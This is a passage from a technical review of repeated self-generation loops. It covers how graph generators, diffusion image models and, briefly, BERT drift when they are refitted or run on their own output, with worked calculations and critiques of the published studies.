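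Other statistics gave mixed results. Eigenvector centrality, a measure of a node's importance related to PageRank, drifted on the general relativity network for Chung–Lu and BTER but not for Kronecker. On the power grid and router networks, it drifted slightly for Chung–Lu and BTER, while Kronecker had severe problems. The number of nodes within a given distance was badly wrong on those two networks in the first copy, as happens when a model family cannot represent the source.

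Over the rounds, BTER graphs spread out and lost more and more of the links between distant parts of the network. Aguinaga and Weninger find this reasonable in retrospect, since the model handles each group separately. Chung–Lu graphs developed an increasingly well-connected core surrounded by a growing region with few edges.

Sampling noise could produce the Chung–Lu core, so the core may not be a bias. If the model draws every edge independently, a node of degree 1 gets one new edge on average but has a 37 percent chance of getting none. If it gets none, the next fit sets its expected degree to 0, and it stays isolated in every later round. After ten rounds, a node that started with degree 1 has an 84 percent chance of being isolated, compared with 18 percent for a node that started with degree 10. The expected number of edges doesn't change, so the edges concentrate among the surviving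 nodes and form a dense core.

This explanation fits two other details. The power grid, which lost low-degree nodes, has an average degree of only 2.7. On the roundworm network, where the average degree is 22 and few nodes would disappear by chance, the graphlet distance for Chung–Lu and BTER fell instead of rising. Aguinaga and Weninger read this improvement as a bias in favour of such networks, and they may be right. Repeating the chain with a version of the model that reproduces every degree exactly would test the explanation directly. No node could then become isolated by chance, so if a core still formed, this kind of noise wouldn't be the cause.

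They also tested three extensions of Chung–Lu on the router network. A version designed to close triangles preserved clustering only slightly better than the original and still drifted. Another, designed to preserve assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree, did no noticeably better than plain Chung–Lu. Evidently, a property can erode over several rounds even when a modeller builds it in on purpose.

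### Eleven models on five networks

Sikdar and colleagues used none of the 2016 networks. Besides Clique-Ring and the airline network, they chose networks of emails within a European research institution, chess competitions, and co-authorship in condensed matter physics. Average clustering ranges from 0.18 in the chess network to 0.75 in Clique-Ring, and average path length ranges from 2.5 to 250.

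| Model | Edge count over ten rounds | Most visible change |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | Held | Clustering and path length fall at once |
| Chung–Lu | Held | Clustering and path length fall at once |
| BTER | Held | Clustering or path length drifts slowly |
| Stochastic block model | Held | Little in most statistics, but fewer communities |
| CNRG (node grammar) | Held | Slow loss of clustering, none on Clique-Ring |
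| Hyperedge grammar | Mostly held | Different mix of small subgraphs |
| BUGGE (node grammar) | Fell clearly on three networks | Shorter paths, same clustering |
| Kronecker | Grew exponentially | Ever denser graphs |
| Two graph autoencoders | Far too high from round one | Ever higher clustering, ever shorter paths |
| GraphRNN | Rose on one network, fell on another | No consistent pattern |

Almost all the models marked "held" for edge count are fitted using counts of edges, degrees or densities, so those results were predictable. Portrait divergence is more informative. Chung–Lu, BTER and BUGGE reproduced the PageRank distribution well but did poorly on portrait divergence. Sikdar and colleagues suspect that these models are not sensitive enough to how edges mix across larger parts of the graph. The block model and CNRG scored well on both measures.

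Chung–Lu did surprisingly well on graphlets, given that it destroys clustering immediately. This is probably because four-node stars dominate the graphlet counts in networks with hubs, so a model that preserves degrees gets most of the graphlet vector right even if it doesn't preserve triangles.

### Neural generators

A graph autoencoder learns a list of numbers for each node, called an embedding. To decide whether to join two nodes, it multiplies their embeddings entry by entry, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability. Sikdar and colleagues tested two autoencoders, one based on a convolutional neural network and a simpler linear one. Both are good at link prediction, which means guessing which edges are missing from a network. But as generators, both produced far too many edges in the first round on all five source graphs, about as many as the Kronecker model produced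 in its last rounds.

A model can be good at link prediction and very bad at generating graphs because link prediction only requires it to rank pairs of nodes. It can rate every pair too high and still get a perfect score, but to generate a graph it needs the right probabilities. The sigmoid, the usual function for the last step, turns a sum of 0 into a probability of 50 percent. The airline network joins only 0.37 percent of its possible pairs, which corresponds to a sum of about −5.6. If a typical unrelated pair had a sum near 0, the copy would have about 2.1 million edges, or 135 times as many as the source. The paper doesn't isolate the cause, but an error of this kind would explain the result, and one comparison of edge counts would be enough to find it.

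GraphRNN builds a graph step by step with two recurrent neural networks, one for adding nodes and one for adding their edges. It added a modest number of edges to the airline network, lost most of the edges in Clique-Ring after the first round, and did comparatively well on the email network. On the two real networks with results, its PageRank distributions were about as far off as those of Erdős–Rényi graphs. Sikdar and colleagues consider it too early to draw conclusions, which seems right, since each GraphRNN result comes from effectively one chain.

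NetGAN trains one neural network to imitate random walks through the source graph and another to distinguish the imitations from real walks, then assembles a new graph from the imitations. It never completed a round, and nobody investigated why, so the study contains no evidence about NetGAN's biases. The results for neural networks therefore rest on three models from 2020 or earlier, two of which fail, apparently for the same reason.

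### Tracking the fitted parameters

Each round produces a fitted model as well as a graph, and the model's parameters can show changes that the usual statistics miss. Sikdar and colleagues examined these parameters at rounds 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 of the Clique-Ring chains, but this was practical for only four models. Among the rest, Erdős–Rényi parameters barely change, and neural network parameters are hard to interpret. Chung–Lu, BTER and hyperedge grammars have meaningful parameters, but too many for a person to interpret.

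The stochastic block model sorts nodes into blocks, records how densely each pair of blocks is connected, and draws new edges at random with those densities. In the first round it captured the ring, since most blocks had links to only two others. Over later rounds the number of blocks fell, and the pattern shifted towards a core and a periphery, with many nodes in the core blocks and the rest in sparse blocks around them.

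This model has trouble preserving small cliques. Suppose one block covers ten neighbouring cliques of Clique-Ring. The block has 40 nodes and 69 edges, so the model joins about 9 percent of the node pairs in it. A random graph of that size and density has about 7 triangles, while the original had 40. The next fit then has only patches of slightly different density to work from instead of cliques, and it may well merge some of those patches.

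The block model was one of the two best models overall, but this is weak evidence that the statistics missed a serious change. Its good scores come mainly from the real networks, while the parameters come from Clique-Ring, where every model except CNRG did rather badly. The parameters do show what kind of change took place, namely that communities merged into a core, whereas a high portrait divergence shows only that distances in the graph are wrong.

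BUGGE gives a clearer example. It searches for the small subgraph that most shortens the description of the whole graph, collapses each occurrence into a single node, and repeats. This produces a grammar, a set of rules for replacing a node with a subgraph. On Clique-Ring, its first grammar had one rule for building cliques and one for chaining them. The clique rule didn't fix clique size, so five-cliques became common in later rounds. Eventually the main rule described a five-clique, although the source has only four-cliques.

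The edge count alone would show a slight increase. Even if every node ended up in a five-clique, the ring would have 4,400 edges instead of 3,500, and average clustering would rise from 0.75 to 0.84. Many different changes could produce those two numbers, but the rule immediately shows which one occurred and why.

CNRG (clustering-based node replacement grammar) first sorts the nodes into a hierarchy of clusters. It then replaces a small cluster with a placeholder node, stores the cluster and the number of edges that crossed its boundary as a rule, and repeats this until the whole graph is encoded. To generate a graph, it expands the placeholders and reattaches the boundary edges at random among the nodes that had them. On Clique-Ring, it extracted two rules, a four-clique used 500 times and a ring of 500 placeholders. Through all 50 rounds, every generated graph was identical to the source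 apart from node labels.

Random reattachment does no harm here because each clique has just two boundary edges, on two interchangeable nodes. In a real network it matters which edge goes where, and CNRG's chains on real networks slowly lost clustering. The limit on rule size may also have helped. Sikdar, Hibshman and Weninger (2019), in *Modeling Graphs with Vertex Replacement Grammars*, tried limits from two to ten nodes per rule and settled on four, which is also the size of the cliques. The 2020 paper doesn't state its limit. With a limit of three, no ordinary rule could contain a whole clique, and the copies might not be exact. The section on chains that do not drift considers whether exact copying is desirable.

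Comparing parameters between rounds also tests the fitting procedure. From the second round on, the data come from a model with known parameters, which a sound fit should approximately recover. The Kronecker chains fail this test.

### Kronecker graphs

The Kronecker model has four parameters, a, b, c and d, arranged in a two-by-two initiator matrix. With 4,096 nodes, we can give each node a different label of twelve binary digits. To get the probability of an edge, we compare two labels digit by digit, take a for each pair 0–0, b for 0–1, c for 1–0 and d for 1–1, and multiply the twelve numbers. The expected number of edges is (a + b + c + d)¹²/2. We divide by two because the twelfth power counts each edge in both directions.

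All Kronecker chains in the 2020 study gained edges exponentially. On Clique-Ring, all four parameters tended towards 0.999. With 2,048 nodes, these values connect about 99 percent of all pairs, so a sparse ring of 3,500 edges becomes an almost complete graph with about two million edges.

*Scalable and Interpretable Graph Modeling with Graph Grammars*, the slides of Sikdar's doctoral defence, gives the fitted parameters for five rounds of one chain. The multiple next to each graph is apparently its edge ratio. The slides don't name the network, but the matching figure in the paper shows the airline network, and the first row below roughly fits that network. The last column gives the result of the formula above for each fitted matrix, assuming 4,096 nodes.

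| Graph | Edge ratio | Matrix fitted to it (a, b = c, d) | Edge ratio implied by the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1.0 | 0.99, 0.61, 0.11 | 0.8 |
| Round 1 | 0.7 | 0.99, 0.68, 0.13 | 1.7 |
| Round 2 | 1.4 | 0.99, 0.72, 0.19 | 3.3 |
| Round 3 | 2.8 | 0.99, 0.76, 0.27 | 6.8 |
| Round 4 | 5.3 | 0.99, 0.80, 0.36 | 13.9 |
| Round 5 | 9.5 | 0.99, 0.84, 0.44 | 26.2 |

The first copy has 30 percent fewer edges than the source, but in this chain the model nearly doubles the number of edges in every later round. An evaluator who checked only the first copy would conclude that the model loses edges.

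The table also shows that the growth comes from the fitting step. The graph in round 1 came from the matrix in the row above, so a sound fit should have returned roughly 0.99, 0.61 and 0.11. The fitted matrix instead implies about 2.5 times as many edges as the graph has. In every later round, the factor is between 2.4 and 2.8. The sampling step is fairly accurate by comparison, giving each new graph only somewhat fewer edges than its matrix implies.

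So the growth is not due to a limit on what Kronecker graphs can represent. It could come from a real bias in the fitting method, but it looks as if the software fitted each generated graph at one size and then drew the next at twice that size. Each doubling multiplies the expected number of edges by a + b + c + d, here 2.5 or more, so the graph would grow even if the fit were perfect. If we assume 2,048 nodes, the matrices fitted in rounds 1 to 5 imply edge ratios of 0.7, 1.3, 2.4, 4.7 and 8.4, close to the actual values. Counting each edge twice during fitting would have a similar effect, though it matches the actual values less well.

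This is an inference from a few rounded numbers, and checking the code or running one new chain would settle it. The 2016 results also give reason for suspicion, because the degree distributions of Kronecker graphs mostly held steady for ten rounds, which seems unlikely if the number of edges had doubled each time. Aguinaga and Weninger illustrate the test with a Kronecker chain that is shown losing edges. The same illustration in Aguiñaga's dissertation includes two fitted matrices, whose entries sum to 2.0 and then 2.2. At a constant size that would mean more edges, so the illustration is probably a sketch rather than a measurement.

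### A check against theory

The Kronecker model is still the best available check on the method, because mathematicians derived one of its biases without using a loop. In *An In-Depth Analysis of Stochastic Kronecker Graphs*, Seshadhri, Pinar and Kolda (2011) proved that the model's degree distribution cannot follow a power law, in which the number of nodes falls as a fixed power of the degree, or a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the degree has a bell curve. Instead, it oscillates between a lognormal and a much faster, exponential decline. *Properties of stochastic Kronecker graphs* (2014) gives a separate proof that the degree distribution cannot follow a power law.

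The oscillation comes from the binary labels. All nodes with the same number of zeros in their labels have the same expected degree, and each additional zero multiplies it by (a + b)/(c + d). For the first matrix in the table, this factor is 2.2. Nodes with six zeros have about 2.3 neighbours on average, and those with seven about 5.2. A node's degree typically varies by about the square root of its expected value, so the two groups overlap and the distribution looks smooth. For the matrix from round 5, the two averages are about 165 and 236, but the degrees typically vary by only about 13 and 15, so the groups form separate peaks.

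Sikdar and colleagues found such oscillations in the later rounds of the airline chain and concluded that the test can reveal a bias encoded in the model. The test did find a real property of the model, but they already knew the theorem, so it was not a blind test. The peaks also became so distinct partly because the graph kept getting denser. The proof assumes a fixed matrix and a fixed average degree, so the theorem doesn't predict the increase in density and is no evidence that this increase is also a bias.

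Seshadhri and colleagues show that adding a little random noise to the matrix at each level removes the oscillation and gives a lognormal distribution. A stricter check would use this noisy version in the chain and keep the number of edges constant. The peaks should then disappear if the loop detects the bias that causes the oscillation and not a side effect of the software.

They also found that many nodes in Kronecker graphs have no edges. In the Graph500 benchmark, which supercomputer operators use to compare machines, 51 to 74 percent of nodes are isolated, depending on the size of the graph. The remaining nodes therefore have an average degree between 32 and 62, although the benchmark specifies 16. *Degree Distribution Identifiability of Stochastic Kronecker Graphs* (2023) links the number of isolated nodes to the model's parameters. If a program silently drops isolated nodes when it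 saves a graph, the next fit in the chain uses a smaller and denser graph than the one generated, so evaluators should record the node count before and after saving.

The theorem also casts doubt on Aguinaga and Weninger's explanation for the Kronecker model's failure on the roundworm network, which is that the network's degrees don't follow a power law. The model cannot produce a power law for any network, so the failure must have another cause.

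### The conflict over hyperedge grammars

A hyperedge replacement grammar starts from a clique tree, which divides a graph into small, overlapping groups of nodes and arranges the groups as a tree. Each group becomes a rule for attaching new nodes and edges to a few existing nodes. To generate a graph, the program applies these rules at random, using common rules more often.

Aguinaga, Palacios and colleagues (2016), in *Growing Graphs from Hyperedge Replacement Graph Grammars*, ran the loop on four of the networks from the other 2016 study. Over ten rounds, the graphlet correlation distance stayed level and sometimes fell, while it rose steadily for Chung–Lu and Kronecker. They write that they don't know why, but suggest that the grammar may be converging on the rules that matter. *Learning Hyperedge Replacement Grammars for Graph Generation* (2018) reports the same result and adds that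 the number of rules stays roughly constant. But in 2020 Sikdar and colleagues found drift and concluded that the model seems biased towards cliques, which would make sense for a method built on clique trees.

The difference in statistics may be enough to explain the conflict. The correlation distance reveals little about the number of graphlets, while the 2020 study tracked their relative frequencies. The 2018 paper reports both kinds of measurement for a single round, and they disagree strongly.

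| Network | Four-cliques in the source | Four-cliques in the copy | Graphlet correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet routers | 9,863 | 9,997 | 1.41 |
| General relativity | 320,385 | 320,039 | 1.10 |
| Enron emails | 2,341,639 | 49,355 | 0.51 |
| Computer science | 16,713,192 | 1,809,570 | 1.59 |

The Enron copies have the best distance of the four, although they have lost 98 percent of their four-cliques. The router copies have almost exactly the right number of four-cliques but a much worse distance. So this distance could stay flat over ten rounds even if the number of cliques changed hugely.

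The table also fits poorly with the 2020 conclusion, because the grammar loses cliques on two networks and gains almost none on the others. The evidence for a bias towards cliques is quite thin. Sikdar and colleagues saw the hyperedge graphs move upwards in their two-coordinate plot of graphlets. By their account, the vertical axis mainly reflects four-node stars, while four-cliques belong to the horizontal axis. An upward move therefore suggests more stars and fewer paths and tailed triangles. It doesn't show that cliques increased, and they say only that the move could be due to cliques and stars.

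Different source data could matter too, since the 2020 study shares no network with the earlier ones. The networks in the earlier studies have between two and five edges per node, while the 2020 email network has 16. Sikdar, Hibshman and Weninger write that hyperedge grammars only work on small, tree-like graphs, and that other graphs lead to large and clumsy rules. But density alone doesn't predict the outcome. In their single-round comparison, hyperedge grammars had a graphlet correlation distance of only 0.23 on the dense email network, about the same as CNRG, and 1.24 on the much sparser airline network.

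The implementation is the hardest factor to judge. In the earlier studies, the program learned its rules from four samples of 500 nodes each and forced every new graph to have a set size, which rules out drift in size. The 2020 paper doesn't give its settings for this model, but it mentions stability problems and suggests that they come from the clique tree, which is not unique for a given graph. Aguiñaga devotes a chapter of his dissertation to how different ways of building the tree affect the grammar and its graphlet distance.

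The statistic is the most likely explanation for the conflict, since it doesn't require any difference in how the model behaved. Someone could check this in an afternoon by running the grammar on the general relativity network for ten rounds with the 2018 settings and recording both the correlation distance and the raw count of each graphlet. Until then, it isn't safe to describe hyperedge grammars as either "stable" or "biased towards cliques".

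### Later uses of the test

A search of preprints for the test by name finds only four papers, all from the University of Notre Dame group that introduced it. None covers graph diffusion models such as DiGress, which are newer than the models tested in 2020, so the results above may not hold for diffusion models. Other researchers may have run similar loops under another name.

DiGress would raise the same practical problem as GraphRNN because it also learns from a set of graphs. Fifty copies of one network are a poor substitute for a varied set, since a model can memorise and reproduce that network without learning about the range of graphs it might come from. It would be better to start with different graphs that share a known property, such as planarity. A program can check whether each generated graph is planar, so the share that fails in each round would show whether the model is becoming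 worse at preserving that property.

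## Results on image generators

The Infinity Mirror studies of graphs do not cover diffusion models, but researchers have run many loops on diffusion models for images. The drift is visible in the generated pictures, but the last pictures reflect the training data, the labels and the sampler settings as well as the model's biases. A 2026 proof shows that a single sampler setting can cause drift even in a model that learns perfectly.

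### How a diffusion model makes an image

To train a diffusion model, a program mixes random noise into real images. In a common version, a pixel value x becomes

e^(−t/2) × x + √(1 − e^(−t)) × z,

where z comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and t sets the amount of noise. At t = 0.1, 95 percent of the pixel value remains and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.31. At t = 10, hardly anything but noise is left.

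A neural network learns to estimate the score, which is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and follows this direction in hundreds of small steps, usually adding a little fresh noise each time. It stops slightly before t = 0, because the score becomes hard to estimate there. A conditional model also receives a label, such as "7" or "cat", specifying what to generate.

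### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Comparing images pixel by pixel would not work, since two good photographs of cats can differ in every pixel. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, instead compares two sets of images by their features, which are numbers that a trained image classifier computes from each image. The usual classifier is Inception-V3. We fit a Gaussian to the features of each set and calculate

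FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean features, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, this is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If one set has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other has 0.5 and 0.8, the FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

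FID depends only on means and covariances, so it can miss differences in the shape of a distribution. Suppose a feature has two equal, narrow peaks at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its variance is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, so its FID from a single bell curve with mean 0 and variance 4.25 is zero. Like the Jensen-Shannon divergence, FID also grows with the square of the drift, so random steps would produce a cumulative curve that rises in a straight line.

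### Cross-hatched faces and illegible digits

The best-known artifacts come from *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, first released in 2023. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, on 70,000 photographs of faces, then trained each new model from scratch on 70,000 faces generated by the previous one. A cross-hatched pattern spread over the faces and grew stronger in every round. The researchers call it "possibly an architectural fingerprint" and compare it to aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a program resamples an image too coarsely.

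This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. In 2021 the developers of StyleGAN published an alias-free successor. If the hatching did not grow in a chain that used the successor on the same faces, that would be good evidence that the architecture causes it. The hatching also appeared, less prominently, when every training set included the original photographs, so it does not depend on removing all real data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* found that only fresh real images in every round can prevent the decline, and *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025) repeats this conclusion in its review of earlier work.

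Alemohammad and colleagues also ran a label-conditional diffusion model on MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. By the tenth round, the digits were illegible. The researchers attribute this drift to sampling noise.

Guidance, a sampler setting that pushes each image towards a more typical example of its label, changed the outcome. Even at a low strength of 0.25, the digits stayed realistic but lost nearly all their variety, until the model was producing roughly one version of each digit. Two scores distinguish these outcomes: precision, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and recall, the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. Both scores fell without guidance, whereas with it precision held up and recall dropped to zero. FID rose in both cases, so it could not distinguish illegible digits from monotonous ones on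 its own.

### The neural resonance study

Vats and colleagues ran a more systematic comparison, with five loops on diffusion models and one on CycleGAN. On MNIST, they retrained one chain with digit labels and another without. In a third chain, they kept the model frozen and started from the features of 10,000 test digits. They repeated the labelled and frozen versions on ImageNet-5, a set of colour photographs of cats, terriers, insects, monkeys and wading birds, with about 10,000 images per class. The CycleGAN loop used a pair of frozen networks that turn images of horses into images of zebras and back.

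Both local and cumulative drift were measured with FID. For the digits, the features came from a custom classifier, because Inception-V3 was trained on photographs. The digit and photograph curves can therefore be compared by shape but not by height.

They also tracked how many directions of variation survive. The participation ratio measures this for the whole set of images. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the features along their principal directions, then

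participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Four directions with equal variance give a value of 4. Variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 12²/84, or about 1.7, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

Intrinsic dimension measures the same thing locally. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours within it, and on a flat sheet, doubling the radius quadruples that number. In m dimensions, the number grows by a factor of 2^m, so you can estimate m from the distances to a point's nearest neighbours. The two measures can differ. Points spread evenly around a circle have a participation ratio of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because from any point you can only move along the circle.

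| Chain | Rounds | Drift levelled off | Participation ratio | Intrinsic dimension | Images late in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, retrained with labels | 100 | Around round 90 | Fell | Fell, then partly recovered | Legible but repetitive |
| Digits, retrained without labels | 100 | Not by round 100 | Fell steadily | Fell, then recovered slightly | Many incomplete digits, no 4s |
| Digits, frozen | 250 | Around round 200 | Fell, then level | Fell, then level | Gradual loss of detail |
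| Photographs, retrained with labels | 10 | Around round 7 | Fell | Fell | Near noise, faint outlines |
| Photographs, frozen | 50 | Within a few rounds | Fell, then level | Rose, then level | Tangled objects, rough hints of the class |
| Horses and zebras, frozen | 200 | No reliable curve | Rose | Rose | Stripes and textures that depend on the start |

The participation ratio fell in all five diffusion chains. Vats and colleagues call this neural resonance, after the resonant tones in Lucier's room. In their theory, it occurs when a loop keeps reducing variation in most directions and the chain is ergodic. They describe what remains as a persistent core that does not depend on how the chain began.

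Sampling noise can also lower the participation ratio. When a Gaussian is repeatedly refitted to n of its own samples, 1 divided by the participation ratio rises by about 1/n per round, as long as the ratio is well above 1. With 50,000 images, a ratio of 20 would only fall to about 19 in 100 rounds. A neural network may well lose variety faster than a Gaussian, but a large fall at this sample size probably comes from the fitting or the sampler.

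The unlabelled digit chain is harder to interpret. Its cumulative FID rose almost in a straight line, as with random steps, but the spread within each digit class shrank almost linearly, as with a bias, so both may be present. The local drift fell sharply for about 30 rounds but then stayed fairly high and uneven, so the chain never looked settled. The digit 4 disappeared only around round 87, so an evaluator who stopped at round 50 would have missed this.

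### Why the photographs collapsed sooner

The labelled photographs lost most of their meaning within five rounds, while the labelled digits were still legible after 100. Vats and colleagues attribute this difference to compressibility. A few numbers are enough to describe a handwritten digit, but a photograph of a monkey needs many more, so each round can lose more information.

Training could explain part of the difference. The digit models trained for 200,000 steps on batches of 256 images, or about 51 million images counting repeats. The photograph models trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 40, or 12 million images. That is less than a quarter as many images, each with about 63 times as many pixel values. A poorly trained model makes larger errors in every round, whatever the data. To separate the two explanations, one could train the photograph model several times longer and see whether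 the collapse slows, or shrink the photographs to the size of the digits and use the same network and training for both.

### Does the end state reveal the model?

If the starting image loses its influence over repeated rounds, the end state should reflect the model. Vats and colleagues support this with a proof for the frozen diffusion loop. The sampler adds Gaussian noise, so the loop has some chance of moving from any image to any other region of image space in a single round. If that chance is never below a fixed level ε, the influence of the starting image is multiplied by at most 1 − ε each round.

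The proof does not establish how large ε is. For images with hundreds or thousands of pixels, ε could be so small that the guarantee matters only after an enormous number of rounds. Even then, the end state of a frozen loop reflects the training data as well as the architecture.

The argument is weaker for retrained loops because the model changes every round along with the data. After a chain loses the digit 4, the next model has no 4s to learn from. In theory the noise could still produce one, but in practice the loss is effectively permanent, as with the coin that gets stuck on heads. Which digit disappears may depend on chance.

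The experiments don't settle the question either, because no two chains with the same model type started from different sources. They do suggest that the end state depends on much more than the type of model. The two retrained digit chains used the same basic network, training recipe and source, but the chain with labels levelled off and the one without them did not.

The two studies of MNIST also disagree. Without guidance, Alemohammad and colleagues' digits were illegible after ten rounds, while Vats and colleagues' labelled digits kept their identity for 100. Sample size can't explain this, because the studies used 60,000 and 50,000 images per round. Guidance could explain why the labelled chain's digits were legible but repetitive, if Vats and colleagues used it, but not why their unlabelled chain also produced recognisable digits for far more than ten rounds, since it had no labels to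 guide it. Differences in the network or its training are a more likely cause, so neither result should be generalised to all diffusion models.

CycleGAN adds no noise, so the same photograph always leads to the same result. Different photographs settle into different patterns, and a single chain shows only one of them. An audio experiment in the same study suggests that a loop can reveal the model even without noise. Vats and colleagues passed a reading of *War and Peace* 50 times through a filter that imitates a room's acoustics. If the filter keeps one frequency at full strength and another at 90 percent, the second falls to 0.5 percent after 50 passes. The end state then reveals the room's strongest frequencies, provided the recording contained them, although the loop is not ergodic and doesn't meet the definition of neural resonance.

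A direct test on a frozen diffusion model would take little computing time. It would start one chain from digits and another from pictures of clothing, and measure the FID between them in each round. If the FID falls to the level found between two samples from a single chain, the starting images no longer matter. Comparing the end state with that of a second model of the same type, trained on different data, would then show how much of it comes from the architecture.

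### Plateaus caused by copying

A chain can also level off because its models have begun to copy their training images. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, then trained each new model only on the previous model's output. They measured the average distance from each generated image to the nearest image in that round's training set. With 32,768 photographs to start, the first models produced new images, but after several rounds the models could only reproduce their training images. The distance fell almost exponentially, and faster for smaller datasets; with 1,024 photographs, even the first model copied its training images.

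Once a model copies its training set, the chain keeps whichever images were in the data when the copying began. Local drift then becomes small, so the chain appears to have converged on images the model is biased toward. The repetitive digits reported by Vats and colleagues might be an example, though they could also come from a real bias toward typical shapes. Measuring how far each generated image is from its nearest training image would help distinguish the two explanations.

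The participation ratio may not detect copying. Shi and colleagues found that the generated images gathered in many tight clusters while their overall range, which mostly determines the ratio, stayed about the same. An evaluator may also want to find copying, as in the privacy audit in *Anchored or Drifting*.

### Drift from stopping early

*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, by Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, assumes that the network learns the score exactly, that the sampler follows it exactly, and that data is unlimited. The only imperfection is that the sampler stops at a small time t₀ instead of 0, which leaves a little noise in every generated image. The next model learns this noise as part of the data, and its own sampler adds more.

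Let α be the share of fresh real data in each round. The theorem states that for any α between 0 and 1 (but not equal to either), the chain converges to exactly one distribution:

limit = α × (source smoothed by t₀) + α(1 − α) × (source smoothed by 2t₀) + α(1 − α)² × (source smoothed by 3t₀) + …

"Smoothed by t" means shrunk and mixed with noise according to the formula at the start of this section. Each round multiplies the distance to the limit by at most √(1 − α) × e^(−t₀/2). As α approaches zero, the limit approaches a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, which for an image means pure noise. Without fresh data, the distribution after N rounds is the source smoothed by N × t₀.

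Take the two peaks at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Let t₀ be 0.1, which is unrealistically large but keeps the numbers small, and use no fresh data. After N rounds, the peaks are centred at ±2e^(−0.05N), and each has a variance of 1 − 0.75e^(−0.1N). Two equal bell curves form separate peaks only if their centres are more than one standard deviation from the midpoint. Squaring both sides gives

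4e^(−0.1N) > 1 − 0.75e^(−0.1N), or 0.1N < ln(4.75) ≈ 1.56.

The peaks are therefore still separate in round 15 and have merged in round 16.

| Round | Centres of the two curves | Standard deviation of each | Number of peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | ±2.00 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1 | ±1.90 | 0.57 | 2 |
| 5 | ±1.56 | 0.74 | 2 |
| 10 | ±1.21 | 0.85 | 2 |
| 15 | ±0.94 | 0.91 | 2 |
| 16 | ±0.90 | 0.92 | 1 |

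The drift comes entirely from the stopping time t₀, since this network has learned every dataset perfectly and has no bias toward a single peak. An evaluator who saw the drift would probably conclude that the network does have such a bias, like the bell curve fitted to the heights of adults and children. A larger sample would not expose the mistake, but changing t₀ would, as in the sweeps under "Finding the cause when a chain drifts".

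FID would not reveal the merger. With the value itself as the only feature, the cumulative FID rises smoothly from 0.56 in round 15 to 0.60 in round 16. By then the local FID is only about an eighth of its round-one value, so the chain appears to be settling down just as its most important characteristic disappears.

Fresh data would hide much of this effect. With α = 0.1, about 79 percent of the limit consists of copies that have been smoothed at most 15 times and so still have two peaks.

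### Which structure disappears first

The theorem also predicts that finer features of a distribution fade faster. We can describe a distribution by a series of components called Hermite modes. First-degree modes capture the mean, second-degree modes the variances and correlations, and higher-degree modes finer departures from a bell curve, such as separate peaks and unusual tails. Each round without fresh data multiplies a mode of degree n by e^(−n × t₀/2). With t₀ = 0.1, ten rounds leave 61 percent of the mean, 14 percent of a fourth-degree mode and less than 1 percent of a tenth-degree mode. If a tenth of the data is fresh in each round, these shares eventually settle at 66, 31 and 13 percent.

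"Fine structure" here does not mean fine detail in an image. Stopping early leaves noise in the pixels, which adds fine-grained variation. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, however, reports that CIFAR-10 images lost about half of their fine-grained variation in eight rounds with 10 percent fresh data. Khelifa and colleagues attribute this loss to smoothing by the learned sampler, not to early stopping.

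Those experiments used a stopping time of 0.001, at which the two peaks in the example would not merge until round 1,559. Many samplers also remove leftover noise in a final correction. Early stopping is therefore unlikely to explain a collapse within five or ten rounds, such as that of the ImageNet-5 photographs. It matters more for long chains, samplers that stop unusually early, and claims about where a chain must eventually end.

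### Drift from imperfect learning

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, study the opposite case, in which early stopping does no harm but the network estimates the score imperfectly. When the errors are small, each round adds divergence proportional, within constant factors, to the average squared error of the score. Fresh data reduce the influence of old errors, so that an error made m rounds ago has a weight of (1 − α)^(2m). With 10 percent fresh data, an error from ten rounds ago still has 12 percent of its original weight. If every round makes an equally large error, the weighted errors add up to about 5.3 times the error of a single round with 10 percent fresh data, and 1.3 times with 50 percent.

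The direction of the drift can differ too. Early stopping pulls every source towards the same Gaussian, but learning errors can cause drift in any direction. In one simulation with 10 percent fresh data, a ten-dimensional mixture of Gaussians spread out over 20 rounds instead of contracting.

Khelifa and colleagues also point out that the network can output wrong directions during denoising whose effects cancel out before the image is finished, so the distribution of images stays correct. A loop that compares only finished images cannot detect such an error, however many rounds it runs.

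## Results on language models

A loop on a language model can pass a whole text, a single word or a number from one round to the next. Most researchers keep the model frozen, because prompting a model takes far less computing time than retraining it. Some of them interpret the end of the resulting chain of outputs as the model's prior. That seems right for certain chains, but the endpoints of others resulted from how the model picks an answer or from the sampler settings.

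### Masking and refilling words in BERT

BERT, a language model from 2018, learns to predict hidden words in a sentence from the words on both sides. It therefore gives probabilities for a missing word, but not for a whole sentence. In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) used a chain to get whole sentences from BERT. They hid one randomly chosen word, drew a replacement from BERT's probabilities, and repeated this many thousands of times. In their example, "food was running short" becomes "time was running short" and then "time was running out".

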